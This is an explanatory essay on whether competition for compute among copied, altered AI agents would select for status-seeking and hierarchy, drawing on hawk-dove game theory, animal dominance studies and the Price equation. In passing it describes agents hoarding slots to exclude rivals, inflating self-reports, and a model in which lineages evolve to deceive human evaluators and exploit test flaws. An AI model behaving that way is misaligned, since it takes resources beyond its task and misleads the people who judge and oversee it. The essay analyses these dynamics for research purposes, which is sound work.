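# Would selection among copied AI agents favour status-seeking and hierarchy-forming dispositions?

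## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling other software when needed. It consists of files, so anyone who has them can copy the agent, alter the copy and run both. If the copies together need more computing power than their owner has, they will compete for it. In some animal and human groups, competition for food or land has occurred alongside ranks, fights over rank and habits of deference. It is an open question whether competition for computing power would spread similar tendencies among copied AI agents.

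Suppose a computing cluster has 100 slots, each running one agent. Every night the operator's software copies each agent once, with a small change such as a reworded instruction, leaving 200 agents for 100 slots. All 200 get a short trial in the morning. The 100 that earn the most keep a slot until the next night, and the software deletes the rest. An agent may keep its slot because it writes good code, or because the other agents let its requests through first. If they defer to it because it habitually pushes ahead, its copies may push ahead too.

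A copied agent is a running instance made by duplicating another agent's files. A lineage is all the agents descended by copying from one ancestor. Compute scarcity means that agents could use more processing time, memory or budget than there is. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a small working version of the cluster. Twenty agents, all running on the same language model, solved arithmetic problems for pay. Whenever one went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so any change in the population came about without any agent trying to win.

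The worry about such populations comes from evolutionary theory. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that economic and military competition would select for selfish, power-seeking AI. Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that people decide which systems to copy, much as breeders do with animals, and can favour docile ones. Both sides accept that AI evolving outside human control would be dangerous. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) continue the debate over how close that danger is.

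### What a copy inherits

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent system as

Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}).

Here ψ is the language model, whose weights are the numbers set by training. C is the context, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before any task) and the agent's accumulated memory. W is the set of tools the agent can call. Γ is the architecture, meaning the order in which the parts run and, where several agents work together, which agents hand work to which others. What an agent tends to do in a given situation depends on ψ and C together, while W limits what it can do.

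Copies can differ in any of these. The prompt is the easiest to vary, since one new sentence makes a new variant, and it was the only thing that varied in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues. Altering weights takes further training. Memory changes as an agent works, so a copy made on Friday carries four more days of notes than one made on Monday. *CoEvolve* (2026) describes agents whose adaptation depends on parts like these, which persist from one task to the next. An agent copied with its memory passes on what it learned last week, which an animal does not do through its genes, so inherited and learned behaviour are harder to tell apart in agents.

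Copying changes the make-up of a population only when three conditions hold, which Lewontin (1970) put in their usual form in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the features that affect success (heredity), and some variants survive and reproduce more than others (differential propagation). When all three hold, selection occurs, and the heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. Selection cannot occur among exact copies because they do not vary.

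The effect compounds. Suppose agents with one reworded prompt leave 1.1 descendants a night for every one left by agents with a rival prompt. If the reworded prompt starts in one agent out of 100 and isn't lost early by chance, the ratio of agents with that prompt to all others grows on average by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, in 50 nights, which raises its share of the cluster from one percent to just over half.

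Lewontin drew two conclusions that matter for software. First, the mechanism of inheritance is irrelevant. A population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or culture, and the same applies to copied files. Second, selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, selection still favours the one that divides faster. Likewise, an agent that people like to copy would spread even on a cluster with empty slots. Scarcity matters more narrowly, because an agent gains little from going first when no other agent has to wait.

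What selection favours also depends on the surroundings. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman's group let RNA molecules replicate. When a chemical that slows replication was present, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so resistance brought no advantage. Similarly, a prompt that makes an agent hold on to its slot could give the agent an advantage on a full cluster but not on an empty one.

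The conditions apply to each trait separately. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later version, from 1985, in which Lewontin expected any trait that meets all three principles to evolve. A population of agents can therefore be under strong selection for cheap answers but none for status-seeking. For status-seeking to spread through its own effects, agents must differ in how much they seek status, their copies must inherit the difference, and the difference must affect how many copies each agent leaves.

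### Rank, and the wish for resources

The study of rank in animals began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who as a boy recorded which hens in a yard pecked which, and in 1922 published the pecking order he had found. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that biologists settled on after decades of argument. Dominance is a pattern in repeated contests between two individuals, in which the same one keeps winning and the other yields by default instead of escalating. It can also be defined by its benefit, as priority of access to a resource, gained by force or threat and kept because others yield. Between AI agents, force would mean something like cancelling another agent's job or revoking its access to a tool.

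Prestige is rank that others grant freely because they value someone's skill or help. If the agents on the cluster send hard problems to one agent because it usually solves them, and let its jobs go first so that it can, that agent has gained prestige without threatening anyone. A hierarchy is a stable pattern in a group of who yields to whom, and it can arise through threats or prestige. Every hierarchy needs members who give way, so selection might act on readiness to defer as well as on readiness to claim rank, since an agent that yields at once wastes no budget on disputes.

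The word "dominant" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Assertive, trainable and older dogs are perceived as more dominant* points out that students of animal behaviour treat dominance as a relation between two individuals, while human psychology has treated it as a personality trait. The trait is much closer to a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, which a copy can inherit. The disposition at issue here is status-seeking, the tendency to put more effort into raising one's rank, by dominance or by prestige, than the task needs.

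Gathering resources is different from seeking status. An agent with a large job may request ten more slots from an idle pool and return them when it finishes, without any regard for who ranks above whom. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry cites Stuart Russell's line that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", the standard illustration of how self-preservation can follow from an ordinary task with no evolutionary history behind it. Boudry and Friederich therefore separate that argument, which also covers gathering resources, from the claim that natural selection will instil a drive for dominance.

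Hoarding compute is therefore weak evidence that an agent seeks status. Removing the shortage would provide better evidence. If slots become plentiful and the agent still spends its budget getting others to acknowledge it as coordinator, a wish for resources no longer explains much, though an agent that expected a later shortage might do the same. Primatologists learned a similar lesson in the mid-twentieth century. They often used access to food and success in mating as stand-ins for dominance, until studies showed that aggression, mating and access to food frequently did not go together, as Strauss and colleagues recount.

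### Two kinds of competition

The benefit of high rank depends on whether some individuals can keep others away from a resource, as they can in contest competition. When water is short, the highest-ranking female vervet monkeys get more of the water that collects in tree holes, because one animal can occupy a hole. The computing equivalent is a slot that an agent can reserve and refuse to release.

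In scramble competition, no one can exclude others from a resource, so the fastest or most efficient user gets the most. Cattle on open grassland compete this way because each mouthful leaves less for the herd and no cow can guard the field. Agents do the same when they share a service that answers a fixed number of requests a minute from whoever sends them. An agent gets more done if it sends its requests sooner or needs fewer of them, and it wastes any time it spends impressing the others.

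The two kinds of competition can favour opposite traits. Large beetles tend to win contests, but small beetles that move faster can do better in a scramble. For agents, a setting may determine which kind occurs. As described, the 100-slot cluster is mostly a scramble, because the software awards slots by earnings and no agent can interfere with another's. If every agent had permission to cancel other agents' jobs, the cluster would become a contest, even with the same hardware and shortage.

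### Three questions that come apart

The claim that competition among copies would favour status-seeking contains three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

A population of copied agents can change without selection. Some lineages die out by chance, and a language model told to reword prompts may tend to make them longer or bossier, so each generation shifts a little even though no variant has an advantage. To distinguish these effects from selection, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control, in which they removed agents at random and left copying and rewording unchanged.

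High rank may or may not bring a copy more descendants. In animals it usually does, according to Strauss and colleagues, but not always, and winning and holding a high position can have drawbacks. On the cluster, a high-ranking agent might get its requests served first and earn more, or it might equally spend the day settling disputes while its subordinates earn the money that keeps their slots. If the operator kept or deleted whole teams according to their joint earnings, leading a team would give an agent no advantage over its team-mates.

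What spreads among copied agents may be a disposition or only a learned arrangement. A copy that inherits the instruction "never release a slot you hold" will act on it among strangers as well as acquaintances. If it instead inherits a memory file noting that agent 12 always gives way, it will be just as domineering towards agent 12, but the habit has no target once the copy is moved to another cluster. Position itself can also pass from parent to offspring. In spotted hyenas and many Old World primates, the young take their rank from their mother by convention. Similarly, a copied agent may receive its parent's priority level from the scheduler, or a team's architecture Γ may name one member as the manager. High rank would then persist in such lineages for generations without any disposition to seek it.

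A hierarchy can exist without any member being disposed to seek status. If a scheduler lets the older job go first whenever two collide, every agent yields to every older one. This produces a perfect ranking of agents that may have no dispositions about rank.

Chance can do some of the same work. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, give the probability that n individuals fall into a strict order when a coin toss settles every pair:

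P = n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

If chance decided which member of each pair dominated, the probability of a straight order, in which each member dominates everyone below it, would be 75 percent for three individuals and 37.5 percent for four. For ten it would be about one in ten million, so straight orders in larger groups need some further explanation. Existing differences in strength or temper could produce them, but *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* explains that when many members are about equally strong, they tend to form circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Slightly altered copies of one agent would be about as evenly matched as competitors can be. The simulations of Chase and Lindquist do not rely on differences between individuals. Every pair interacts, and circles turn into straight orders much faster than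 the reverse. The results fit the behaviour of small groups of hens well.

Hens peck, and an aggressive temper may be common to all of them, but differences in temper need not decide which animal becomes dominant. *Social hierarchy is established and maintained with distinct acts of aggression* describes experiments in which male fruit flies from genetic lines that lunge a lot at rivals met males from lines that lunge little. Males from both kinds of line became dominant at chance levels. Nearly all the lunging came after dominance was settled, and the winner did almost all of it, so an observer who counted lunges would have mistaken a result of rank for its cause.

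Chase and Lindquist also report an experiment that would suit copied agents. Researchers let cichlid fish form dominance relationships, separated them for two weeks so that they would forget one another, and then put the same fish back together. In isolated pairs, the same fish dominated 94 percent of the time, which suggests that lasting individual differences mattered a great deal. In groups of four, the same fish dominated in only 75 percent of pairs, and 73 percent of the groups formed a different hierarchy the second time. An experimenter could test agents without the two-week wait by copying the top-ranked agent, deleting the copies' memory of the others, and putting them into fresh groups on the same cluster. If the copies repeatedly rose to the top without an inherited priority level to help them, their weights or prompt would contain something like a disposition. If they landed anywhere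 in the order, the original agent's rank would have come from its particular group.

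## Theory: when competition for compute rewards rank

High rank brings an agent more copies only if rank gives it some benefit and other agents have a reason to give way. Biologists study both conditions with the hawk-dove game, which grew out of *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973). The paper examined why animals so often fight their own kind with restraint. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer do not attack a rival that exposes its flank. Maynard Smith and Price showed that such restraint can benefit the individual, whereas earlier explanations usually appealed to the good of the species.

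They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a behaviour that, once most of a population has adopted it, leaves no rare variant able to produce more offspring. The idea doesn't require individuals to reason about their strategy, so it applies equally well to agents that software copies and deletes. In their simulation of five fighting styles, an all-out fighter averaged −19.5 points against other all-out fighters, while one that fled at the first dangerous move averaged +19.5 against them. A "retaliator", which fought dangerously only when attacked, was stable. Other researchers soon found a second stable outcome, a mixture of all-out fighters and bullies that back down when resisted. The outcome a population reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved, so two clusters with the same rules could develop different habits because they started with different agents.

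### Two agents and one slot

The game in its simple form appears in Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Suppose two equally strong agents want the same slot. A hawk fights for it until one side loses. A dove makes a claim but gives way if the other agent fights, and two doves settle the matter peacefully, each getting the slot half the time. Winning is worth V and losing a fight costs C, perhaps because the loser has burned budget it needed for paid work. Both numbers stand for the effect on how many copies an agent can expect to leave. With V = 6 and C = 10, the average payoffs are:

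| | Rival is a hawk | Rival is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is a hawk | (V − C)/2 = −2 | V = 6 |
| Agent is a dove | 0 | V/2 = 3 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 8p on average, and a dove earns 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p. These are equal when p = 0.6, or V/C in general. Doves earn more and spread when hawks are above that share, and hawks earn more and spread when they are below it. At the balance point everyone averages 1.2. A population of only doves would average 3, but selection would not preserve it, because a single hawk among doves earns 6.

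In a population that is "60 percent hawk", either 60 of every 100 agents always fight or every agent fights 60 percent of the time. The payoffs are the same, but the agents' dispositions differ only in the first case.

The balance also depends on the copying rule. The calculation assumes that a variant spreads according to its average payoff across the population. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* examines a different rule, under which agents compare themselves only with the opponent they have just met and copy that opponent if it did better. A hawk always beats a dove 6 to 0, so hawks take over completely and the average payoff falls to −2. An operator who compared agents in pairs after each dispute and copied whichever did better could therefore end up with far more fighting than one who ranked all 200 agents by total earnings.

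### Letting rank decide

Now suppose the two agents differ in rank, and both follow the rule that the higher-ranked one claims the slot and the lower-ranked one yields. The higher-ranked agent gets 6 and the lower-ranked agent gets 0, for a mean of 3. The lower-ranked agent does best to yield, because fighting would earn it −2 on average, and the higher-ranked agent has no reason to hold back. The rule is therefore stable, and its mean payoff is more than double the 1.2 in the mixed population.

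If the slot is worth 12 and a lost fight still costs 10, the lower-ranked agent earns an average of (12 − 10)/2 = 1 by fighting and 0 by yielding, so it fights. The higher-ranked agent fights back, and the mean payoff drops from 6 to 1. If the two took turns at being higher-ranked, both would average more under the old rule that the lower-ranked agent yields, but neither can restore that rule alone.

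Greater scarcity can therefore create a hierarchy or dissolve it. As long as V is below C, agents following the rank rule earn V²/2C more per meeting, on average, than agents in the mixed population. With C at 10, this advantage is 0.05 when V is 1, 1.8 when V is 6, and close to 5 just before V reaches 10. Above 10, the rule no longer holds. Rank-followers can also spread from small numbers. When V is 6, they earn 1.2 against the mixed population, the same as everyone else, but 3 against each other. Agents that ignore rank average only 1.8 against rank-followers.

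Contestants can settle a dispute using a difference unrelated to strength. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a rule such as "whoever arrived first keeps it" can be stable even if arriving first makes an individual neither stronger nor keener. The opposite rule would be just as stable. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, compared this to animals tossing a coin. Two agents could use start times or identification numbers, provided that both interpret the difference the same way, since they would fight if each believed it was senior.

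The mathematics is more certain than the evidence from nature. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe an experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold sunlit patches on the forest floor. The experimenter netted an owner, waited for another male to settle, and released the first. The new owner always won, as the theory predicted. But in later field observations, the previous owner typically won the patch back. Leimar and McNamara think owners usually win because they fight better or value the place more.

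A rank rule of this kind favours a disposition to claim against lower-ranked agents and yield to higher-ranked ones, so it favours deference as much as dominance. It favours status-seeking only if effort can change rank. If identification numbers settle every dispute, an agent that tries to rise wastes its budget. If rank depends on a title that agents can give themselves, the higher position is worth 6 per meeting, and an agent can benefit from spending nearly that much to get it. Maynard Smith and Parker noted a similar effect in animals, where selection will favour a physical feature, such as skin colour, if it settles contests.

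Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, found that such conventions are stable only if breaking them would lead to a damaging enough fight. But fights normally do not occur when everyone obeys, so a lineage of agents could lose its readiness to fight through random changes over many generations. The loss would stay hidden until some variant stopped yielding.

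### Agents with nothing to lose

So far V and C have been fixed, but Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that they depend on how the rest of the population behaves. C is the difference between the number of offspring an animal could expect after fighting and losing and the number it could expect if it yielded. Suppose that only territory holders breed, territories last a long time, vacancies are rare and every animal respects ownership. An animal without a territory will then almost certainly leave no offspring if it yields. It loses almost nothing even if a fight kills it, so C approaches zero and animals without territories stop respecting ownership. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

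The 100-slot cluster comes close to meeting these conditions if a fixed rank decides who gets a slot. Agents without slots are gone by the next day, so the lowest-ranked agent loses nothing by fighting, even against a much stronger rival. Maynard Smith and Price found the same effect in their simulation. When they gave 60 points for winning, 0 for retreating unhurt and −100 for serious injury, all-out fighting failed. When they scored retreat as low as serious injury, all-out fighting became the best strategy. In nature, newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony.

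Desperados appear wherever a rule leaves some individuals permanently on the losing side. Letting the larger adult win does this, but letting the older animal win does not, because young animals can expect to grow old and so have a future worth protecting. Among AI agents, a permanent rank gives those at the bottom no reason to yield, while a queue in which waiting raises an agent's priority gives it a reason to yield today, as long as the software does not delete it before its turn.

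Grafen also explained why a population with serious fights can look orderly. An animal searching for a territory makes many short visits to test the owners, withdraws each time, and finally fights the weakest owner. An observer therefore records mostly withdrawals. The logs of a computing cluster could similarly show thousands of withdrawals, even if a few damaging disputes decided which agents held the slots.

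### How equals come to be ranked

Copies of one agent may be too alike for strength to rank them, but winner and loser effects can do so. A winner effect means that a past win makes the next win likelier, even against a stranger. A loser effect means that a past loss makes the next loss likelier. In the model of Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016), in *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, all individuals start with the same fighting ability R, and x beats y with probability

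Rₓ / (Rₓ + Rᵧ).

Winning a fight multiplies R by a number above one, and losing multiplies it by a number below one. Suppose the numbers are 1.2 and 0.8, and two equals each start with an R of 1. After one fight, the winner has an R of 1.2 and the loser 0.8, which gives the winner a 60 percent chance in a rematch. A second win raises that chance to 69 percent, so a first fight decided by chance begins to create a difference in rank.

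Individuals in this model fight only if their ability relative to the opponent's is above some threshold. Kura and colleagues let the threshold vary between individuals and found that evolution favoured a single level of aggression in each setting, not a mixture of bold and timid types. At that level, the hierarchy forms quickly, after which no two members both choose to fight. The group ends up ranked even though every member has the same disposition.

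They built on a 1997 model by the biologist Lee Dugatkin, in which individuals in groups of four could not track changes in their opponents' strength. A winner effect alone produced a linear hierarchy, while a loser effect alone produced a clear top position but no clear order below it. With both effects, only first place and sometimes second were clear.

In a language model agent, a winner effect needs some record of the win. An agent with notes showing that its last three demands succeeded may open the next negotiation more boldly. Deleting the notes would remove the effect, and an agent that had never won could show the same effect if it received a copy of them.

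Selection can more durably shape how strongly an individual learns from winning and losing. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated this in 2,000 groups of eight over many thousands of generations. Fighting did more harm when more reproduction depended on rank and when the top ranks took more of that reproduction. Loser effects were strongest where the top individual took all the contested reproduction but all survivors shared an uncontested portion. Low-ranking individuals then gave up contests early and relied on their share. A guaranteed minimum of computing time might have the same effect on agents, since it would give low-ranking agents something to lose by fighting.

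Leimar and Bshary also removed every penalty for fighting. Hierarchies then failed to form because individuals kept fighting instead of submitting. If agents could dispute a slot without penalty, none of them would gain anything by accepting a lower rank.

For ranks to last, agents must also be able to tell one another apart. *Social competition and selection in males and females* (Clutton-Brock and Huchard, 2013) explains that animals in stable groups often recognise one another and avoid serious fights with those that have recently beaten them, which leads to hierarchies. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, which is a lot to remember, but a visible mark of rank, such as a job title, would remove most of the need to remember them. Kura and colleagues found in earlier work that a little information about an opponent's current strength is enough to produce a linear hierarchy. If copies share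 one name, carry no marks and keep no memories, they cannot identify past winners to yield to, and the mixture of hawks and doves is the likelier outcome.

### What an agent could guard

Brown argued in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964) that animals should fight over a resource only when it is scarce and they gain more by guarding it than they lose in time, energy and risk. Brandt's cormorants catch their food in the open sea, where no bird could keep others away, so they defend only a few feet around the nest however scarce fish become. Male sage grouse might be able to guard food, but it is plentiful in the breeding season. They fight instead over positions on a communal display ground, where dominant males accounted for 74 percent of 174 observed matings.

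This idea implies that aggression should peak when food is moderately abundant. When food is very scarce, it isn't worth the effort of guarding, and when it is very plentiful, a guard gains nothing by keeping others away. Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003), in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, contrast this peak with game-theory models in which aggression falls steadily as food becomes more abundant. Their own model predicted that aggression always falls as patches of food become more numerous.

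Two years later, Dubois and Giraldeau (2005), in *Fighting for resources*, modelled the decision to seize food separately from the decision to defend it, because an animal with no food has different things to gain and lose than one that already has some. Aggression now rose as patches became more numerous, and it rose and then fell as group size increased. They judged most experiments consistent with this model but called for direct tests. Theory therefore does not settle whether adding resources makes a group more peaceful.

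The disagreement matters for computing because "scarcity" can mean several things. An operator might halve the number of slots, which makes each one worth more to the agents competing for it and so raises V in the hawk-dove game. Or the operator might keep all the slots but halve the processing time in each, leaving a slot hardly worth guarding. Both changes halve the total supply, but the first could increase fighting while the second could reduce it.

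An agent on a cluster could guard resources by holding the only credentials for a paid service, reserving slots ahead of time or controlling who gets priority in a queue. Once it has the right permission, it can use software to refuse other agents access with almost no effort, while a bird has to patrol its territory. Computing resources may therefore be unusually easy to defend.

Brown described another possibility that fits compute hoarding well. Where birds need a territory to breed, aggression might persist even with ample food, because owners leave more young than the birds they exclude. Suppose an agent reserves three slots and uses one. The two idle slots produce nothing for it, but they keep rivals from running and leaving copies, so the agent's lineage makes up more of the next generation. Selection could then favour agents that exclude rivals more than the task requires.

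Agents gain nothing from such contests if the scheduler ignores how they treat one another. If it assigns slots by lottery, for example, fighting cannot win one, so V = 0. A hawk then gets 0 against a dove, the same as another dove would, and −5 against another hawk. Fighting never does better than yielding and often does worse, so selection works against it. This holds only if the scheduler ignores conduct completely. If it gives priority to jobs that agents themselves have labelled urgent, agents can compete through the labels. They may also fight over something else, such as who serves the best-paying customers, much as sage grouse fight over display positions rather than food.

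### Being chosen

An agent can also rise because others want to work with it. If users choose which agents to run, or agents choose where to send work, a good reputation leads to more copies. Biologists use the term "biological market" when one group makes offers and another chooses among them. Leimar and McNamara describe cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer to eat the clients' skin mucus. Clients respond by leaving or by chasing the cleaner. Freedom to change partners can also help cheats, since a cheat may exploit one partner after another unless partners detect it or switching has substantial drawbacks. An agent on a public marketplace that steadily gains new users would have the same opportunity.

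This route can favour skill or self-promotion, depending on what the choosers can see. Suppose an agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide between doing a job and describing it. If users test the result, describing it helps the agent little, so selection favours skill. If they read only the agent's own summary, selection favours self-promotion, which is status-seeking because the task does not need it. The agent gains prestige in both cases, so its high standing alone does not show which trait selection favoured.

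Honest signals survive when a weak individual cannot produce them or would lose by doing so. A red deer's roar reliably indicates its size or strength. When two funnel-web spiders dispute a web, they vibrate it, which reveals the difference in their weights, and the lighter one retreats. This signal is reliable only because spiders cannot normally fake their weight. Maynard Smith reported that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back could turn a likely loser into a winner.

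Maynard Smith and Parker found that when bluffing is easier, a feature that exaggerates strength, such as a mane, spreads if nobody can distinguish it from real size. If others can learn to see through it, most populations come to act on real strength, but some do not. An individual that responds only to real strength avoids being fooled but gives up easy wins its own mane would have brought. In a case where these two situations are equally common, such individuals spread only if C is less than twice V. With C = 10, they would spread at V = 6 but not at V = 4, where bluffing would persist even though individuals could detect it.

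False claims about motivation are a harder case because anyone can pretend to be determined. Early theorists therefore expected signals of motivation to collapse. But Leimar and McNamara cite a later analysis by the biologist Magnus Enquist, in which a bluffer risks an attack from an opponent that really is determined.

Any agent can write "I am the most reliable agent here", whether or not it is true, so the claim alone doesn't distinguish good agents from poor ones. A deposit would. Suppose an agent has to stake 10 units of budget on each job and forfeits them if the work fails a check. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time loses an average of 0.5 units per job, while one that fails 40 percent of the time loses 4. If offering the deposit brings in extra business worth 2 units per job, only the better agent gains. The record of kept deposits would have to belong to the particular version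 that did the work, because otherwise an altered copy could use its parent's name to attract customers with a reputation it had not earned.

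## Theory: what copying does to selection

The effect of the hawk-dove game's payoffs on a population depends on how much the agents differ, how faithfully copies inherit the differences, and which agents compete for the same slots. Software agents can differ from animals in each of these ways.

George Price, Maynard Smith's co-author on *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, found an equation that separates some of these effects. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

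Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ xₙ* (zₙ′ − zₙ).

Here z is any property of an agent expressed as a number, such as 1 if its prompt tells it to dispute slots and 0 if not. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z over one round of copying. An agent's fitness, f, is the number of copies it leaves, and f̄ is the average fitness. The first term, a covariance, is the effect of selection, and it is positive if agents with a higher z tend to leave more copies. The second term covers changes during copying. In it, zₙ′ is the average z among the copies of type n, and xₙ* is that type's share of the population after selection.

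Suppose 10 percent of agents have a prompt that makes them prone to contests, and these agents leave an average of 1.2 copies each while the others leave 1.0. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02. After one round of exact copying, the contest-prone share is 0.12/1.02, or 11.8 percent. In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for the whole rise of 1.8 points, and the transmission term is zero because every copy has its parent's prompt.

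If rewording removes the contest-prone instruction from 15 percent of the copies that should have inherited it, the second term becomes −1.8 points. The share then stays at 10 percent round after round, despite the 20 percent advantage. Biased rewording can also produce the same change as selection. If both prompts leave equal numbers of copies, but rewording inserts the instruction into 2 percent of the copies that would otherwise lack it, the share rises from 10 to 11.8 percent. An experimenter who saw only those two percentages could not tell this from selection, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues needed a neutral control.

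The equation is true of any population by definition. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) recounts how Nowak and Highfield criticised it as a mere tautology and Frank replied that being a tautology is a strength. The equation can't predict whether contest-prone agents will leave more copies, but an experimenter can use it to work out what to measure.

### Where heritable differences come from

With two types of agent, the first term in this example equals p(1 − p) × 0.2/f̄, where p is the contest-prone share and p(1 − p) is the variance. The same advantage raises the contest-prone share by 4.5 percentage points in a round when half the agents carry the prompt, but by less than 0.2 when 99 percent do. When all of them do, the variance is zero, so selection adds nothing.

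One exact copy of an agent may earn twice as much as another because it was given easier jobs, or because the language model, which generates text partly at random, happened to produce a good solution. Its own copies do not inherit that luck, so making more of them does not change the makeup of the population. The exception is an agent that saves the solution to its memory before the software copies it.

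People and software make agents differ by editing prompts, training weights further, adding tools or letting memories build up. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes lineages that vary through training and multiply when companies deploy them or when developers train one model on another's output. Two lineages can therefore compete on one cluster even if each copies itself exactly. Selection can replace one with the other, but it then stops until somebody introduces a new variant.

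Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, also concludes that a language model that reproduces only by copying its weights exactly does not evolve. Hintze then studied very small models that reproduced with errors. In one lineage, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring in each generation were exact copies, and every error in the rest was fatal. When Hintze added text that had no function, an error in that text did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the error. Selection improved such models only in the traits it acted on, and their other traits drifted. By analogy, a disposition towards rank that has no effect on copying could become more or less common by chance.

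Because most errors with any effect are harmful, selection tends to reduce the error rate. If two lineages each leave 1.2 copies per agent, but 15 percent of one lineage's copies are defective, that lineage grows by a factor of only 1.02 a round, while the one that copies perfectly grows by 1.2. In organisms, chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep the error rate above zero. Hintze argues that a language model could lower its own error rate to zero, which may limit its evolution. Its lineage would then keep whatever dispositions it had at that moment, deferential or domineering, until people changed its files or another lineage displaced it.

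A lineage can also do well by tolerating copying errors. Suppose a prompt has a fitness of 1.3, but rewording ruins 25 percent of its copies. Its numbers are multiplied by 0.975 each generation, so it shrinks. A prompt with a fitness of 1.1 that loses 5 percent of its copies to rewording grows by a factor of 1.045 and takes over. Harris describes this effect in biology, where it is called "survival of the flattest" and has been confirmed in experiments with viruses. A blunt instruction such as "never release a slot" might survive rewording better than a page of conditions about when to share, and could spread partly for that reason.

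### Agents that design their successors

An agent that writes its own successor could change it far more in one generation than rewording does, and the changes would not be random. Harris models this as an infinite tree. Each point is a possible program, and its branches lead to the successors it might produce, each with a fixed probability. A lineage moves outward along the branches and never returns to an earlier program. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive.

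Fitness need not rise in such a tree. If every program produces only one kind of successor, which is always slightly less fit than its parent, then all the programs running at any moment are identical. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and the second term, which measures the change from parent to successor, is negative in every generation. Fitness can decline all the way to zero.

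What matters over many generations is a quantity Harris calls the lineage exponent, the long-run geometric mean of the average fitness among a program's descendants:

g = lim (f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁)^(1/s), as s grows without limit.

A lineage that multiplies by 1.5 in each of three rounds and by 0.2 in the fourth has an ordinary average of 1.175. But it ends with 1.5³ × 0.2 = 0.675 times the agents it started with, so a lineage that holds steady will overtake it. Copies are especially exposed to bad rounds because, as Lo and Zhao point out, instances of one lineage may share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them. A contest-prone lineage might win most of its disputes and still disappear if its conduct occasionally led operators to shut down every copy at once.

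A program's descendants can have a lower exponent than it does, but never a higher one, because its exponent already reflects its best line of descent. When every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however many copies it leaves at first.

Harris found a condition that guarantees improvement. Under "η-locking", every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which is as fit as the original and can produce only copies of itself. Good designs then survive alongside their redesigned successors, so a failed redesign cannot erase them. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest fitness that reachable programs attain or approach. If instead a fraction η of each program's successors are only required to be at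 least as fit as their parent, the average can oscillate forever, and the theorem guarantees only that its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the highest reachable fitness.

Under locking with bounded fitness, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. Harris and Hintze thus reach a similar end state, a population dominated by exact copiers, by different routes.

A program can have high fitness without being useful to people. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Under locking, the population ends up with both at their maximum. Self-promotion could take the place of deception in the model if evaluators rewarded it on top of good work. Harris suggests using objective tests rather than human judgement to decide which programs are copied, which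 could remove the selection for deceiving evaluators, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

The theorem does not extend to contests over rank. Harris leaves out communication, coalitions and strategic interaction between lineages, and assumes that each program's fitness is independent of which others are running, unlike in the hawk-dove game.

### How operators divide the slots

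The outcome can also depend on whether agents compete only with their neighbours or with a wider population. Consider two clusters of 100 slots each. Cluster A holds 50 contest-prone agents and 50 others, and cluster B holds 100 others. In A, each contest-prone agent takes 1.2 times the share of a neighbour that isn't contest-prone, so together they take 60/110, or 54.5 percent, of A's slots in the next round. What happens to their share of both clusters depends on how the operator divides the slots:

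| | Slots in A | Slots in B | Contest-prone agents | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25% |
| Next round, fixed slots | 100 | 100 | 54.5 | 27.3% |
| Next round, slots follow output | 80 | 120 | 43.6 | 21.8% |

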